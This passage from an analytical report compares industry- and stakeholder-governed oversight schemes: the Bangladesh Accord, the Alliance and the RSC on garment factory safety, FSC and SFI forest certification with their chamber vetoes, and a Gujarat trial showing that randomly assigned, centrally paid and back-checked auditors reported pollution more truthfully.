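Both programmes were responses to the collapse of Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka. Large cracks appeared in the building on 23 April 2013, and the bank and shops on the lower floors closed. Several thousand garment workers went in the next morning under pressure from their managers, and the building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. Donaghey and Reinecke (2017), in *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility*, point out that two of the factories inside had been audited shortly before, and that the workers had no collective voice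 with which to refuse to go in.

### The Accord's contract

A draft safety agreement existed before the Rana Plaza collapse. According to Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group that helped negotiate it, Bangladesh's factory owners' associations promised to help redraft it but did not follow up, and Gap contributed to the text but was unwilling to sign. After the collapse, two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed a new agreement with eight Bangladeshi unions and about 40 brands. By July 2015, 220 brands had signed, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

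The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) put a steering committee in charge of the Bangladesh Accord programme, with up to three members from the unions, up to three from the brands and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour. If the members could not agree, the majority decided, so neither side could pass a decision without a vote from the other side or the chair. Factory owners could sit only on an advisory board.

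The committee appointed a safety inspector, who could not also work for a company, a union or a factory. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports unless there was clear evidence of malfeasance or incompetence. The inspector chose the engineers. A brand could submit its own inspections for use in the programme, but the inspector's team still had to visit the factory at least once.

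Each report went to the factory's managers, its workers' representatives and the brands within two weeks, and to the public within six weeks, along with any repair plan. The Accord also had to publish a list of all the factories its brands used, but it did not have to say which brands used each factory.

Brands paid for the programme in proportion to how much they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. They also promised to negotiate terms that let their suppliers afford the repairs, or to help in another way, such as with loans. Without such a promise, a brand can demand new fire doors and then insist on a price for shirts that leaves no money for them.

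Workers could complain confidentially to the inspector. Brands had to make their suppliers respect workers' right to stay out of a building they reasonably thought unsafe, without losing pay. Brands also had to make suppliers keep paying workers for up to six months if a factory closed for repairs. A factory that refused to cooperate got a notice, then a warning, and then lost the brand's business.

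### The Alliance

Gap, Walmart and other North American companies launched the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July 2013, also for five years. Its board had four company members, four outside members and an independent chair. The companies funded it through fees, with the largest companies paying up to $1 million a year. Engineering firms approved by the Alliance inspected the factories, and the Alliance published the repair plans. It also ran a workers' helpline and cut off factories that failed to make repairs.

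Alliance members had a contract too, but only with each other, so no union could enforce it. Donaghey and Reinecke call the Alliance a form of industry self-regulation and the Accord a form of "transnational co-determination", after the German system in which workers help run companies.

The two programmes used largely the same engineering standard, based on Bangladesh's building code, and some factories supplied brands in both. Differences between the programmes' results are therefore unlikely to come from the standard.

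### Both programmes repaired most of what they found

When the Alliance closed in December 2018, it reported that its factories had corrected 93% of the faults its inspectors had found. According to its final report, as cited in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018), 428 factories had finished all their repairs and the Alliance had cut off 178 for lack of progress. The Accord covered about 1,600 factories, more than twice as many as the Alliance, and put its own repair rate at about 85% in May 2018, when its first five years ended.

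The two programmes cannot be ranked by these percentages, because they are from different months and each programme calculated its own. Expelling a factory that has fixed few of its faults can also raise the repair rate without making anyone safer. Suppose 100 factories have ten faults each, and 80 of them fix nine while the other 20 fix four. The repair rate is 80%. If the programme then expels those 20 and stops counting them, the rate becomes 90%. The Alliance's 93% is for its affiliated factories, so it probably leaves out many of the 178. The Accord's figure may have the same problem.

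A repair rate is also a poor measure of whether the worst hazards have been fixed, since a missing exit sign and a missing fire alarm each count as one fault.

The government's programme, which covered factories outside the Accord and the Alliance, provides a rough comparison group. Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved* gives its results for February 2018. Of 754 factories, only 14% had fixed more than half of their problems, and 21 factories, or 3%, had fixed them all. Some of the gap between this programme and the other two reflects differences between the factories, because a large exporter with a Western customer has more money and more to lose than a small workshop. But the gap is so wide that pressure from buyers probably explains a good part of it, and both the Accord and the Alliance had that pressure, although only one gave unions votes on its board.

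The Alliance also reached many workers. Fibre2Fashion's *93% remediation in Alliance-affiliated factories complete* reports that the Alliance trained nearly 1.6 million workers in fire safety and that safety committees were running in 181 factories. Its director, James Moriarty, told PBS that its helpline averaged 6,000 calls a month and that workers had the phone number on the backs of their ID cards. IndustriALL counts 1,831 complaints resolved under the Accord and its successors up to 2026, but this figure isn't comparable with the number of helpline calls, since a call may be a question unrelated to safety.

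### What the union votes plausibly changed

In 2018, the programme with unions on its board and the one without had similar repair records. They differed in what workers and outsiders could insist on.

Publication is the weakest example, since the Alliance published its plans too. But the Alliance's companies could have changed that policy among themselves. Under the Accord, the inspector had a contractual right to publish and a deadline for doing so, and brands could not change the contract without the unions.

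The right to refuse unsafe work bears directly on Rana Plaza, where the workers had seen the cracks. Unions may well have got this clause into the Accord, since they negotiated the text and their members enter the buildings. But the right was hard to use. The clause bound brands to make factories respect it, so a woman who refused to go in had to hope that a buyer in Europe would take her side against her manager. Few Bangladeshi garment factories had a strong union to help her.

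Bair, Anner and Blasi found a similar contrast in their interviews for *The Political Economy of Private and Public Regulation in Post-Rana Plaza Bangladesh* (2020). The Accord had made factories substantially safer, but the government and the industry resisted its efforts to give workers more power because they feared managers would lose control of a very large and cheap workforce.

The Accord also outlasted the Alliance, which ended after five years. The Alliance's brands planned to hire a local company to monitor their suppliers, and Clean Clothes Campaign records that monitoring of the Alliance's factories passed to the government inspectorate, whose programme had the 3% completion rate. The Accord's unions signed a follow-on agreement with more than 190 brands in 2018, and unions and brands signed others in 2021 and 2023. About 300 brands have signed the current agreement, the International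 Accord, which also covers Pakistan. Unions had a reason to keep asking for renewal after public attention moved on, although the brands still had to agree each time.

This fits Donaghey and Reinecke's conclusion that a company-led programme can solve problems well in the short run, but that involving workers in governance over the long run requires union representation. Because their study compares only two organisations, it cannot separate the effect of union votes from differences between the brands. Many of the Accord's brands were European companies already used to dealing with unions, and they might have run a more durable programme even without union votes.

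### Taking a brand to arbitration

The unions held half the votes, so they could stop the brands from weakening the programme, but they could not force a brand to act by voting alone. They needed arbitration to do so, in which a private tribunal hears a dispute and gives a binding decision.

Under the 2013 contract, a union that thought a brand was breaking its promises first took the complaint to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either party could then appeal the decision to an arbitrator. Courts in most countries enforce arbitration awards under an international treaty, the New York Convention, so the union could collect in the brand's home country without having to rely on courts in Bangladesh.

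IndustriALL and UNI used arbitration twice, bringing cases in 2016 against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They accused the brands of failing to make their suppliers complete repairs on time and failing to help pay for them. Both brands settled, one in December 2017 and the other in January 2018, so the tribunal never ruled on what the promise to make repairs affordable required. The brand that settled in January agreed to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories and the rest to a union fund for workers in supply chains.

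No other case so far has given outsiders a power like this. Inspectors can find faults and brands can threaten to leave, but arbitration deals with a brand that would rather overlook the faults and stay because the factory is cheap. However, the arbitration cases took more than a year of a five-year agreement and needed lawyers whom a small local union could not have afforded. The settlements kept the brands' names secret, so shoppers never learned which companies had paid. Only a party to the contract can bring a case, so the factory's workers are left out unless a union acts for them.

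The threat of a case may have worked even though there were only two, but nobody can count the repairs that brands paid for because they feared a third.

### Factory owners join the board

The Accord's power to cut off factories provoked opposition. Owners who had lost customers went to court, and by 2018 Sheikh Hasina's government was threatening to shut the programme down. In May 2019 the Accord's steering committee agreed with the main owners' association, the BGMEA, to hand the Bangladesh operation to a new body, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, or RSC.

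According to Bair and colleagues, the state undermined effective private regulation during this period. A government agency in the background made INPO and FINRA stronger, but in Bangladesh the government sided with the companies under inspection. The unions' half of the votes gave no protection against this because those votes counted only inside the committee.

The RSC took over from the Accord on 1 June 2020, along with its staff, offices and programmes. According to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Governance*, the board has 18 directors, six each from the factory owners, the brands and the unions. The unions' share of the votes fell from a half under the Accord to a third.

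Owners and brands now hold 12 of the 18 seats, so together they can outvote the unions on a ballot that needs a simple majority or two-thirds. The owners cannot do this without support from some of the brands that signed the Accord. At full turnout, they need at least four brands for a simple majority and all six for two-thirds.

| | Accord, 2013–2018 | Alliance, 2013–2018 | RSC, since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
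| Who writes the criteria? | Engineering standard shared with the Alliance | Engineering standard shared with the Accord | Inherited from the Accord; the board sets procedures |
| Who picks the assessor? | An inspector chosen by unions and brands | The Alliance approves engineering firms | The RSC, which uses its own staff |
| Who pays? | Brands | Brands | Brands and the garment industry |
| What access? | Factory visits, which brands require | Factory visits, which brands require | The same, though some factories have refused complaint investigators |
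| Who controls publication? | The inspector, within six weeks | The Alliance | The RSC |
| What follows a bad finding? | Loss of Accord customers; arbitration against brands | Loss of Alliance customers | Loss of Accord customers and, on paper, of an export permit |

The brands' contract with the unions continues separately under the International Accord, whose steering committee still has equal numbers of brand and union representatives and an ILO chair. Brands remain liable to the unions for safety in Bangladesh, but they rely on the RSC to do the safety work.

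### Fewer factories cut off

The 2020 handover is a better test of union votes than the comparison with the Alliance, because the board changed while the staff and most of the factories stayed the same. In Clean Clothes Campaign's *Backsliding Toward Disaster* (2025), three campaign groups that observe the Accord's steering committee describe what they think went wrong. They are not neutral, since they want the old balance of votes back, but much of their evidence comes from the RSC's own records and from customs data.

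A factory that will not make repairs first gets a notice, then a warning, and then loses all its Accord customers. The number of factories reaching the last two stages has fallen steeply.

| Year | Factories moved to warning | Factories cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Not reported | 24 |
| 2022 | 99 | 17 |
| 2023 | 32 | 12 |
| 2024, to October | 18 | 5 |

As with FINRA's expulsions, the decline could be good news, since fewer factories should still be resisting repairs after ten years of them. The memo also has no yearly figures for the Accord, so the table shows a decline under the RSC but can't show whether the figures changed when the RSC took over in 2020.

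But the RSC's rules did become softer. A factory at the warning stage can now get extra time if it has shown "willingness/cooperativeness" or has corrected 90% of its original faults. The first test lets RSC staff excuse an owner for having the right attitude, which exposes the staff to pressure they could once have answered by pointing to the rule. Almost every factory meets the second test, including some that still lack a proper fire alarm. In March 2023 the RSC told its board that it was "much easier for the factories to get de-escalated now."

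The penalty also became weaker. Under the Accord, the brands had to drop a failing factory and every other factory with the same owner. In 2019 the steering committee gave up the immediate group penalty. In return, the BGMEA promised that the owners' associations would withdraw a failing factory's export permit within four weeks. If they missed the deadline, the brands were to drop the whole group.

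Where the campaign groups had complete data, withdrawal took more than 13 months on average, and the RSC never imposed the group penalty. Of the 57 factories it cut off up to October 2024, at least 44 were still shipping goods more than 60 days later. One would expect this from a trade association asked to shut down its own members. But 13 of the 57 were still supplying brands that had signed the Accord, and the campaign groups' list of those brands includes Inditex, which has a seat on the RSC's board. Brands could have stopped placing orders without a permit system or anyone's vote.

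### Boilers

The campaign groups say boiler explosions have become the main cause of death in Bangladeshi garment factories. The RSC started its boiler programme in December 2020 and four years later had completed inspections at 265 of 1,476 factories. In January 2025 a boiler that the RSC had not reported inspecting exploded at HDF Apparels in Gazipur and injured at least 30 workers.

The groups blame the delay on the owners' seats, and there is some support for this. When the Accord planned to inspect boilers in 2019, Rubana Huq, then president of the BGMEA and now co-chair of the RSC, objected and said that "self-monitoring must begin". But the delay started before the owners had any seats. Factories refused to cooperate, and brands on the Accord's steering committee argued against moving quickly because doing so would antagonise the BGMEA.

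Experience in Pakistan also weakens the groups' argument. Factory owners have no votes in the Accord's programme there, yet International Accord's *Steering Committee Quarterly Meeting Minutes* (2025) record only 58 external boiler inspections by September 2025, and an estimate that inspecting every boiler would take the existing staff ten years. A first inspection takes three engineers two days, and the factory has to shut the boiler down for 24 hours beforehand, which some factories hadn't done when the engineers arrived. Boiler inspection is slow under either kind of board, although Bangladesh started with a trained inspectorate and Pakistan didn't.

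### What unions, brands and owners say about independence

Staff have reported pressure most directly in the complaint system. The RSC has described "employer interference", in which people from the owners' associations contacted staff about complaints outside the formal process and sometimes asked them not to inform the brands. In November 2021 the owners' directors proposed telling a factory about a complaint before telling its customers, so that the factory could investigate first. Owners might reasonably fear that a brand will cancel orders over a false allegation, but telling the factory first also gives its managers time to find out who complained.

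Between October 2021 and February 2022, the RSC received 103 complaints about safety and 410 about other matters, according to RMG Sustainability Council (2022). The unions want the RSC to handle both kinds.

At the September 2025 meeting, Atle Høie of IndustriALL said that if the RSC would not carry out the agreement, the Accord should either force it to change or withdraw its support. One brand representative argued that the Accord had no legal relationship with the RSC and that only the RSC's own board should discuss its governance. Another accepted that the unions had a point and proposed putting three items to that board in October: the complaint system, allegations of undue influence, and the non-disclosure of a possible conflict of interest.

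The owners also complained about delays in follow-up inspections, which leave a factory waiting for someone to confirm its repairs. They thought the RSC already had enough engineers to avoid these delays, and proposed an outside audit of how it used its resources. The unions opposed the audit and wanted to spend surplus money on more inspections. The owners also have a broader case for their seats on the board. They pay for many of the repairs and know their buildings, and under the Accord foreign companies and unions could cut them off from their largest markets without giving them a vote. These are good reasons to consult the owners, and perhaps to let them appeal, but weaker reasons to let them help decide how many warnings a dangerous factory gets.

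The RSC was slow to publish a record of its 20 October board meeting. RMG Sustainability Council's *RSC Board of Directors (BoD) Meeting* (2026) shows that the directors had still not approved the minutes by 1 December. In December they postponed the wider complaint system, citing cost, staffing and overlap with the brands' own systems, and asked for a phased plan by mid-January.

By April 2026 the unions were preparing to renegotiate the International Accord, according to IndustriALL's *Thirteen years on*. Their demands included a wider complaint system and a governance structure that "works effectively". IndustriALL put the repair rate at 81%, lower than either programme reported in 2018. The lower rate does not necessarily mean that factories have become more dangerous, because the RSC has reported progress differently since July 2025, and many repairs are waiting for an engineer to verify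 them.

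## Rival forest certificates and the votes of environmental groups

Environmental groups stayed away from the oil industry's committee on refinery leaks, where the companies would have outvoted them. In forestry, they helped found their own standards body, the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), in 1993, the year after governments at the Rio Earth Summit failed to agree on a treaty against tropical deforestation. The FSC writes rules for managing forests, and companies that follow them can put its label on their wood and paper.

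The American Forest & Paper Association, the US industry's trade body, responded in the mid-1990s with a more industry-friendly certificate, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). SFI began as an industry-led body and later became a separate organisation with a mixed board. FSC was never industry-led, because companies have only a third of its votes.

### A veto for every chamber

Each FSC member joins an economic, a social or an environmental chamber. According to FSC US, the council's American branch, each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally between members from the global North and South. Members vote on motions at a general assembly about every four years.

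According to FSC's *Voting at the GA 2025*, a motion needs two-thirds of all votes and a majority in each chamber. More than half of each chamber must take part, and abstentions count towards attendance but not towards the result.

Each chamber has a veto because a motion needs a majority in every chamber. Half of one chamber's votes, only a sixth of the total, can stop a motion. At full turnout, the northern companies could do this by themselves. The two-thirds rule alone would not give a chamber a veto, because if all the environmental members voted no and everyone else voted yes, the motion would have exactly two-thirds and pass.

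The campaign group Earthsight published some results by chamber from the October 2022 assembly in Bali, in *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*:

| Motion | All votes in favor | Environmental chamber | Economic chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the culture at FSC's headquarters | 52% | Majority in favor | 29% in favor |
| Make it compulsory to trace certified wood | 74% | 90% in favor | 46% in favor |
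| Require firms that advertise a trading certificate to handle some certified wood | 69% | 93% in favor | 26% in favor |

All three motions failed. Earthsight calls each defeat an industry veto, but the first motion fell short of two-thirds anyway. The economic chamber did decide the other two. One of these was on tracing wood, which matters because a dealer can otherwise pass off uncertified wood as certified. It would have passed with five more percentage points of support among the companies.

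The veto also works against the companies. In the same round of voting, 73% of the economic chamber supported a motion that, according to Earthsight, would have let FSC expel members for denigrating it. The other two chambers blocked the motion.

Environmental groups can therefore stop FSC from weakening a rule, but they need half of the companies' votes to strengthen one. The unions in Bangladesh had a similar problem on the Accord's committee, though they could also take a brand to arbitration.

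### Two sets of rules

Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, compared FSC's American rules with SFI's from 2008 to 2016. The differences included:

| | FSC in the United States | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous peoples | Free, prior and informed consent, on public and private land | A written commitment to respect their rights |
| Old-growth forest | Companies normally map and conserve it | Companies support conservation programmes but need not identify it |
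| Clearing forest for other uses | Banned, with narrow exceptions | No specific policy |
| Threatened species | Companies survey for them or assume they are present | Companies protect them at known sites |

The last row shows how much the wording can matter, since a company that never looks for a rare salamander has no known site to protect. The two schemes also set different limits on the size of clearcuts and on logging near streams.

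Scholars had disagreed about whether competition between certificates strengthens or weakens their rules. Judge-Lord and colleagues thought this was partly because those scholars were measuring different things. A scheme can cover more issues, make more of its requirements mandatory, or set tougher limits, and it can do one of these without the others. So the researchers checked each scheme's rules on 48 social and environmental issues, year by year.

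The two schemes covered a similar range of issues, which hardly changed over the period. SFI often used language like FSC's but left out the mandatory thresholds that cost money. Both schemes became more prescriptive, but FSC did so to a greater extent, so the gap between them grew. FSC's new requirements were also more likely to impose costs on companies, whereas many of SFI's may have benefited them.

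This is fairly good evidence that FSC, which gives environmental groups votes, wrote stricter rules. It is weaker evidence that the votes were the reason, because FSC also attracted companies willing to accept such rules. The comparison covers only the written requirements, not how well anyone audited or enforced them.

### How campaigns and competition changed SFI

Campaigners pressure companies that buy wood and paper, and those companies then ask their suppliers for a certificate. A landowner who finds FSC too expensive needs another certificate that the buyers will accept. SFI therefore has to satisfy buyers without driving away landowners, which would explain why it covers the same issues as FSC with fewer firm requirements.

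Competition would also explain why a trade association gave up sole control of its own programme. The American Chemistry Council, which faces no rival certificate backed by environmental groups, still runs Responsible Care itself. But the effect of competition is hard to prove. For example, both forest schemes began regulating carbon emissions in 2010, and Judge-Lord and colleagues could not tell whether one was reacting to the other or both were reacting to something else.

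### Did certified forests do better?

A strict rule protects a forest only if it changes how people manage it. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015), in *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, tested this in Mexico, which had the third-highest number of FSC certificates in the developing world. They used satellite images to compare annual forest loss from 2001 to 2012 on 64 certified properties with that on 2,946 properties that were never certified.

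The certified properties were larger and farther from cities, and people clear less forest on such properties anyway, so a simple comparison with uncertified properties would have been misleading. The researchers therefore compared changes within each property over time. They repeated the analysis using only the most similar uncertified properties as a comparison group, and then using only the 64 certified properties, comparing years with and without a certificate.

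None of these tests found a significant effect on deforestation. In the matched comparison, certification was associated with 0.03 percentage points more clearing a year, against an average of 0.11%. The margin of error runs from a fall in clearing of roughly a quarter to a rise of about 80%, so the study makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a modest one. The journal version, Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018), reached the same conclusion.

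One likely reason is that early promoters of FSC in Mexico went to forests that were already well run. An earlier study examined more than 1,000 corrections that certifiers had demanded at 35 Mexican properties. Most dealt with minor procedures, and they focused more on social, economic and legal matters than on the state of the forest. Satellites also miss a good deal, because they detect cleared land but not the loss of the best trees or the animals from a standing forest.

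Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024), in *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, used 474 automatic cameras to look for mammals in 14 logging areas in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. They paired each of seven FSC areas with the nearest similar area without a certificate. The cameras took almost 1.3 million photos.

Mammals turned up 1.5 times as often in the FSC areas. The figure was 2.7 times for mammals over 100 kg and 2.5 times for forest elephants, but there was no difference for those under 10 kg. This suggests less hunting, since hunters prefer large animals, and the field teams also found fewer cartridges, snares and camps. FSC companies close old logging roads, forbid the transport of wild meat and send out rangers, so the rules could plausibly have led to this result.

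Still, the study has no photos from before certification, so the five FSC companies may have been better at keeping hunters out all along. A sixth refused to let the researchers in. The study is good evidence that elephants do better in FSC-certified logging areas than in neighboring uncertified ones, but weaker evidence that certification is the cause.

Other results are mixed. Blackman and colleagues cite a study in Indonesia that found less deforestation under FSC but more small gaps in the forest, and another in Sweden that found neither FSC nor a rival certificate improved compliance with the rules for valuable habitats. *Effectiveness and economic viability of forest certification*, a systematic review, classed 54% of the effects on deforestation as positive and 46% as neutral. It classed 70% of the effects on damage to standing forest as positive. The reviewers found no clear sign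 that one scheme worked better than another, but they had little evidence on FSC's main international competitor.

Some evidence also favors SFI. In a Texas study that Blackman and colleagues cite, good logging practices were more common when the timber was going to an SFI-certified mill. In another, landowners with either certificate did more for biodiversity than landowners with none. Neither study accounted for the possibility that careful owners were the ones who sought certificates. But one reasonable argument for SFI is that a loose standard could do more good than a strict one if many more landowners accept it.

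### Ten years of argument over untouched forests

FSC has faced the same argument about its own rules. In 2014 its members voted to protect intact forests, which are large areas without roads or settlements. Certified companies had to set aside 80% of any such forest on their land, according to *FSC GA Motion 45 adopted* (2025) by ATIBT, a tropical timber trade body. ATIBT objected that some companies would have had to stop logging on more than half of their land.

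Members argued about the rule for a decade. According to the motion that replaced the rule, FSC's *Moving Beyond Fixed Thresholds to Outcome-Based Conservation for Intact Forest Landscapes (IFLs)* (2025), only 0.6% of the world's intact forest had FSC certification by 2025. Even if every certified company had obeyed the 80% rule, it would have protected less than half a percent of the world's intact forest.

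Joeri Zwerts, the lead researcher on the camera study and a member of the environmental chamber, proposed the motion. He argued that if an FSC company stays out of a forest that the government has assigned to loggers, a worse company will log it. Utrecht University's *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests* describes six months of negotiation with Indigenous peoples, unions, governments and conservation groups before the vote. The motion passed by a large majority in October 2025.

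The motion replaces the fixed threshold with regional rules based on monitoring of wildlife and forest condition. These could be better than the 80% rule, because a company can leave trees standing while poachers kill the forest's wildlife. But the motion dropped the threshold immediately and left FSC to write most of the new rules afterwards. It also relies on companies to monitor the effects of their own logging and on certifiers to check that they do it properly.

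The three vetoes partly explain why decisions are slow, but a rule that passes all three chambers should be harder for any of them to disown. FSC presents this balanced voting as what sets it apart from other schemes. The assembly also runs out of time. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 motions on the 2025 agenda. FSC (2025) reports that members voted on 36 of them, and names 16 that passed. One of these was a plan for a digital system to track volumes of certified wood, three years after the companies had blocked compulsory tracing.

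### The company still hires the certifier

Accredited certifiers, not FSC itself, inspect forests before issuing a five-year certificate and once a year after that. The company that wants the certificate chooses and pays the certifier.

| | FSC | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria? | FSC, with a veto for each chamber | The trade association at first; now SFI, under a mixed board |
| Who picks the assessor? | The company, from accredited certifiers | The company, from accredited certifiers |
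| Who pays? | The company | The company |
| What access? | Records and yearly site visits | Records and site visits |
| Who controls publication? | The certifier publishes a summary | SFI publishes a summary |
| What follows a bad finding? | Corrections, then loss of the certificate | Corrections, then loss of the certificate |

Environmental groups' votes made a large difference in the first row but none in the next two. In those two rows, FSC matches Responsible Care, where the industry alone writes the criteria.

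FSC's members have known about this conflict of interest for years. In 2017 they passed a motion to look into threats to the integrity of certification. According to Earthsight, the report FSC then commissioned described direct payment of certifiers as such a threat and recommended more research. At the 2021 meeting FSC replied that a new system would raise costs and that few companies might adopt it, and the discussion ended there. FSC's list of passed motions does not include two from 2025, on the integrity of certification and the oversight of auditors.

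The cost is a real concern for a voluntary scheme, because a company can switch to a cheaper certificate. Competition may have improved SFI's rules, but it also makes it harder for FSC to fix its audits. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests how much difference fixing audits could make.

### When the founders leave

Greenpeace International, which helped found FSC, left in 2018. Earthsight reports that many of the original environmental members have also left, complaining that FSC had become a tool for extracting timber. They often object more to how FSC applies its rules than to the rules themselves. In an article carried by The Wire Science, Catharine Grant of Greenpeace once praised full FSC certification as the only system with stringent social and environmental requirements "when implemented correctly".

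When the steelworkers' union stopped working with API, the oil industry could no longer claim that its standard was a joint one. An environmental group that leaves FSC has less effect, because the environmental chamber keeps a third of the votes however many members it has. The groups that stay, such as WWF, gain a larger share of those votes, and FSC can still say that environmental members approve its rules. A group that leaves can criticise FSC more freely but can no longer help to block decisions.

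The remaining environmental members do not always vote for the stricter rule. At Bali, FSC's board proposed to certify plantations on land where companies had cleared natural forest as recently as 2020, when the previous cut-off was 1994. Rainforest Action Network campaigned against the change, warning that it could readmit two paper companies that had together cleared more than two million hectares of Indonesian rainforest. Supporters hoped that companies seeking certificates would have to compensate the communities they had harmed. The change passed easily in all three chambers, with 90% of the environmental votes. Even if Greenpeace had stayed, it could not have stopped the change without persuading many other members.

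## An experiment in Gujarat on who picks and pays the auditor

Offshore oil companies, chemical companies and forest owners choose and pay the firms that audit them. Critics say this makes auditors lenient, but they can rarely prove it, because nobody knows what a stricter auditor would have found. Pollution audits are easier to check, because a second team can measure the same chimney again.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial in Gujarat, in western India, in which the researchers changed who picked and paid the auditors at about half of 473 factories. The factories had been hiring their own auditors, and the trial tests that arrangement. It doesn't test an industry-led body, because the host was a government agency, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

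### Audits that cost less than the measurements

The audits stem from a lawsuit, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, which funds evaluations of public programmes, including this one. In 1995 farmers sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. In response, the High Court required highly polluting plants to get an outside audit every year, on top of the board's inspections.

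Each plant hired an audit firm, whose team visited for about a day in each of three seasons. The team sampled the wastewater and chimney gases, then sent its report to the plant and the board. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could disqualify firms that filed false reports. A plant that filed no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

In practice, the board, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost about $800. Some people said a plant could buy a report for as little as $200. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. The board gave the reports little more than a formal review, and industry went to court to have the scheme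 scrapped because the board didn't follow up on the reports.

### What the researchers changed

The researchers worked with the board and drew the plants from around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have been similar at the start.

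The new system had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **A fixed fee from a central pool.** The auditor got about $900, whatever the report said, from a fund the researchers had raised. This covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges returned without warning to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
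- **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks got $1,050 per audit. The next quarter got $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, so the average stayed at $900.

Near the end of the second year, the engineering colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. Those auditors didn't know this might happen. About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at plants in both groups.

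### How a back-check exposes a false reading

The legal limit for soot and dust in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Suppose a plant emits 165 and its auditor reports 140. The board sees a plausible reading under the limit. Ten days later, a team from an engineering college measures 165.

This doesn't prove that the auditor lied, because emissions vary from day to day. The evidence comes from comparing many of the auditor's readings with back-checks. Here are five invented plants, all with the same auditor:

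| Plant | Auditor's reading | Back-check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 165 | −25 |
| B | 145 | 90 | +55 |
| C | 135 | 310 | −175 |
| D | 140 | 170 | −30 |
| E | 145 | 220 | −75 |
| Average | 141 | 191 | −50 |

An honest auditor's readings would sometimes be higher than the back-check and sometimes lower, and the differences would roughly cancel out over many plants. This auditor's readings are 50 too low on average, and four plants that were over the limit have passed. The readings are also suspiciously alike. Plant B is clean, so a real measurement would have passed it too, but writing down 145 is cheaper than measuring.

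The researchers scored auditors in a similar way. For each pollutant, they divided the difference by the standard deviation of the back-checks, a measure of how widely those readings are spread. This let them combine pollutants with different units into one score. If the standard deviation here were 100, this auditor would score −0.5 for soot and dust.

### How often the auditors were wrong

Where plants hired their own auditors, 73% of the soot and dust readings the auditors reported were between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the back-checks were in that range. The auditors reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the limit, but 59% exceeded it in the back-checks.

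The back-checks did not cluster below the limit, as they would have if the auditors' readings clustered there for an innocent reason, such as plants spending just enough on filters to comply.

The study's estimates for all pollutants together, both air and water, work out roughly as follows:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
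| According to the back-check | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The gap is the study's measure of false reports of compliance, and the new system cut it by about 80%. If auditors never falsely reported a violation, about a third of the "compliant" readings were false when the plant hired the auditor, compared with about one in twelve under the new system.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they too reported more violations at the plants they had been assigned, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

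### What happened to the pollution

Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the plants in the new system, relative to the others. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The average reading was 191, against a legal limit of 30.

Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. J-PAL, a research network to which the researchers belong, describes the result as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, but the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argued against the cap because those plants had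 long records of violations and other samples from them were also very dirty.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many were still over the limit afterwards. These plants had the most to fear from an honest audit, since the board was much more likely to punish large violations. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in under 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for readings above ten times the limit.

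Sending in more government inspectors achieved less for the money. The same team tested this in a companion trial. They wrote in a grant report on Grantome that the improvements were costly because the board had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

### Which part of the package mattered?

The trial can't show the effect of each change, because every plant in the new system got all the changes together. With only 473 plants, the researchers couldn't test each one separately.

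Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the assigned plants when pay for accuracy began, but not at the others. This suggests that the bonus helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. Back-checks may also have helped, since auditors whose work had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at plants that had hired them directly.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor with a fixed fee but no back-checks could still take a bribe. Back-checks alone would leave plants free to hire the most lenient firm. Random assignment would do little good if the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements. If they are right, a central pool like the one some people have proposed for AI assessments would also need a neutral way of choosing the assessor and some check on the work.

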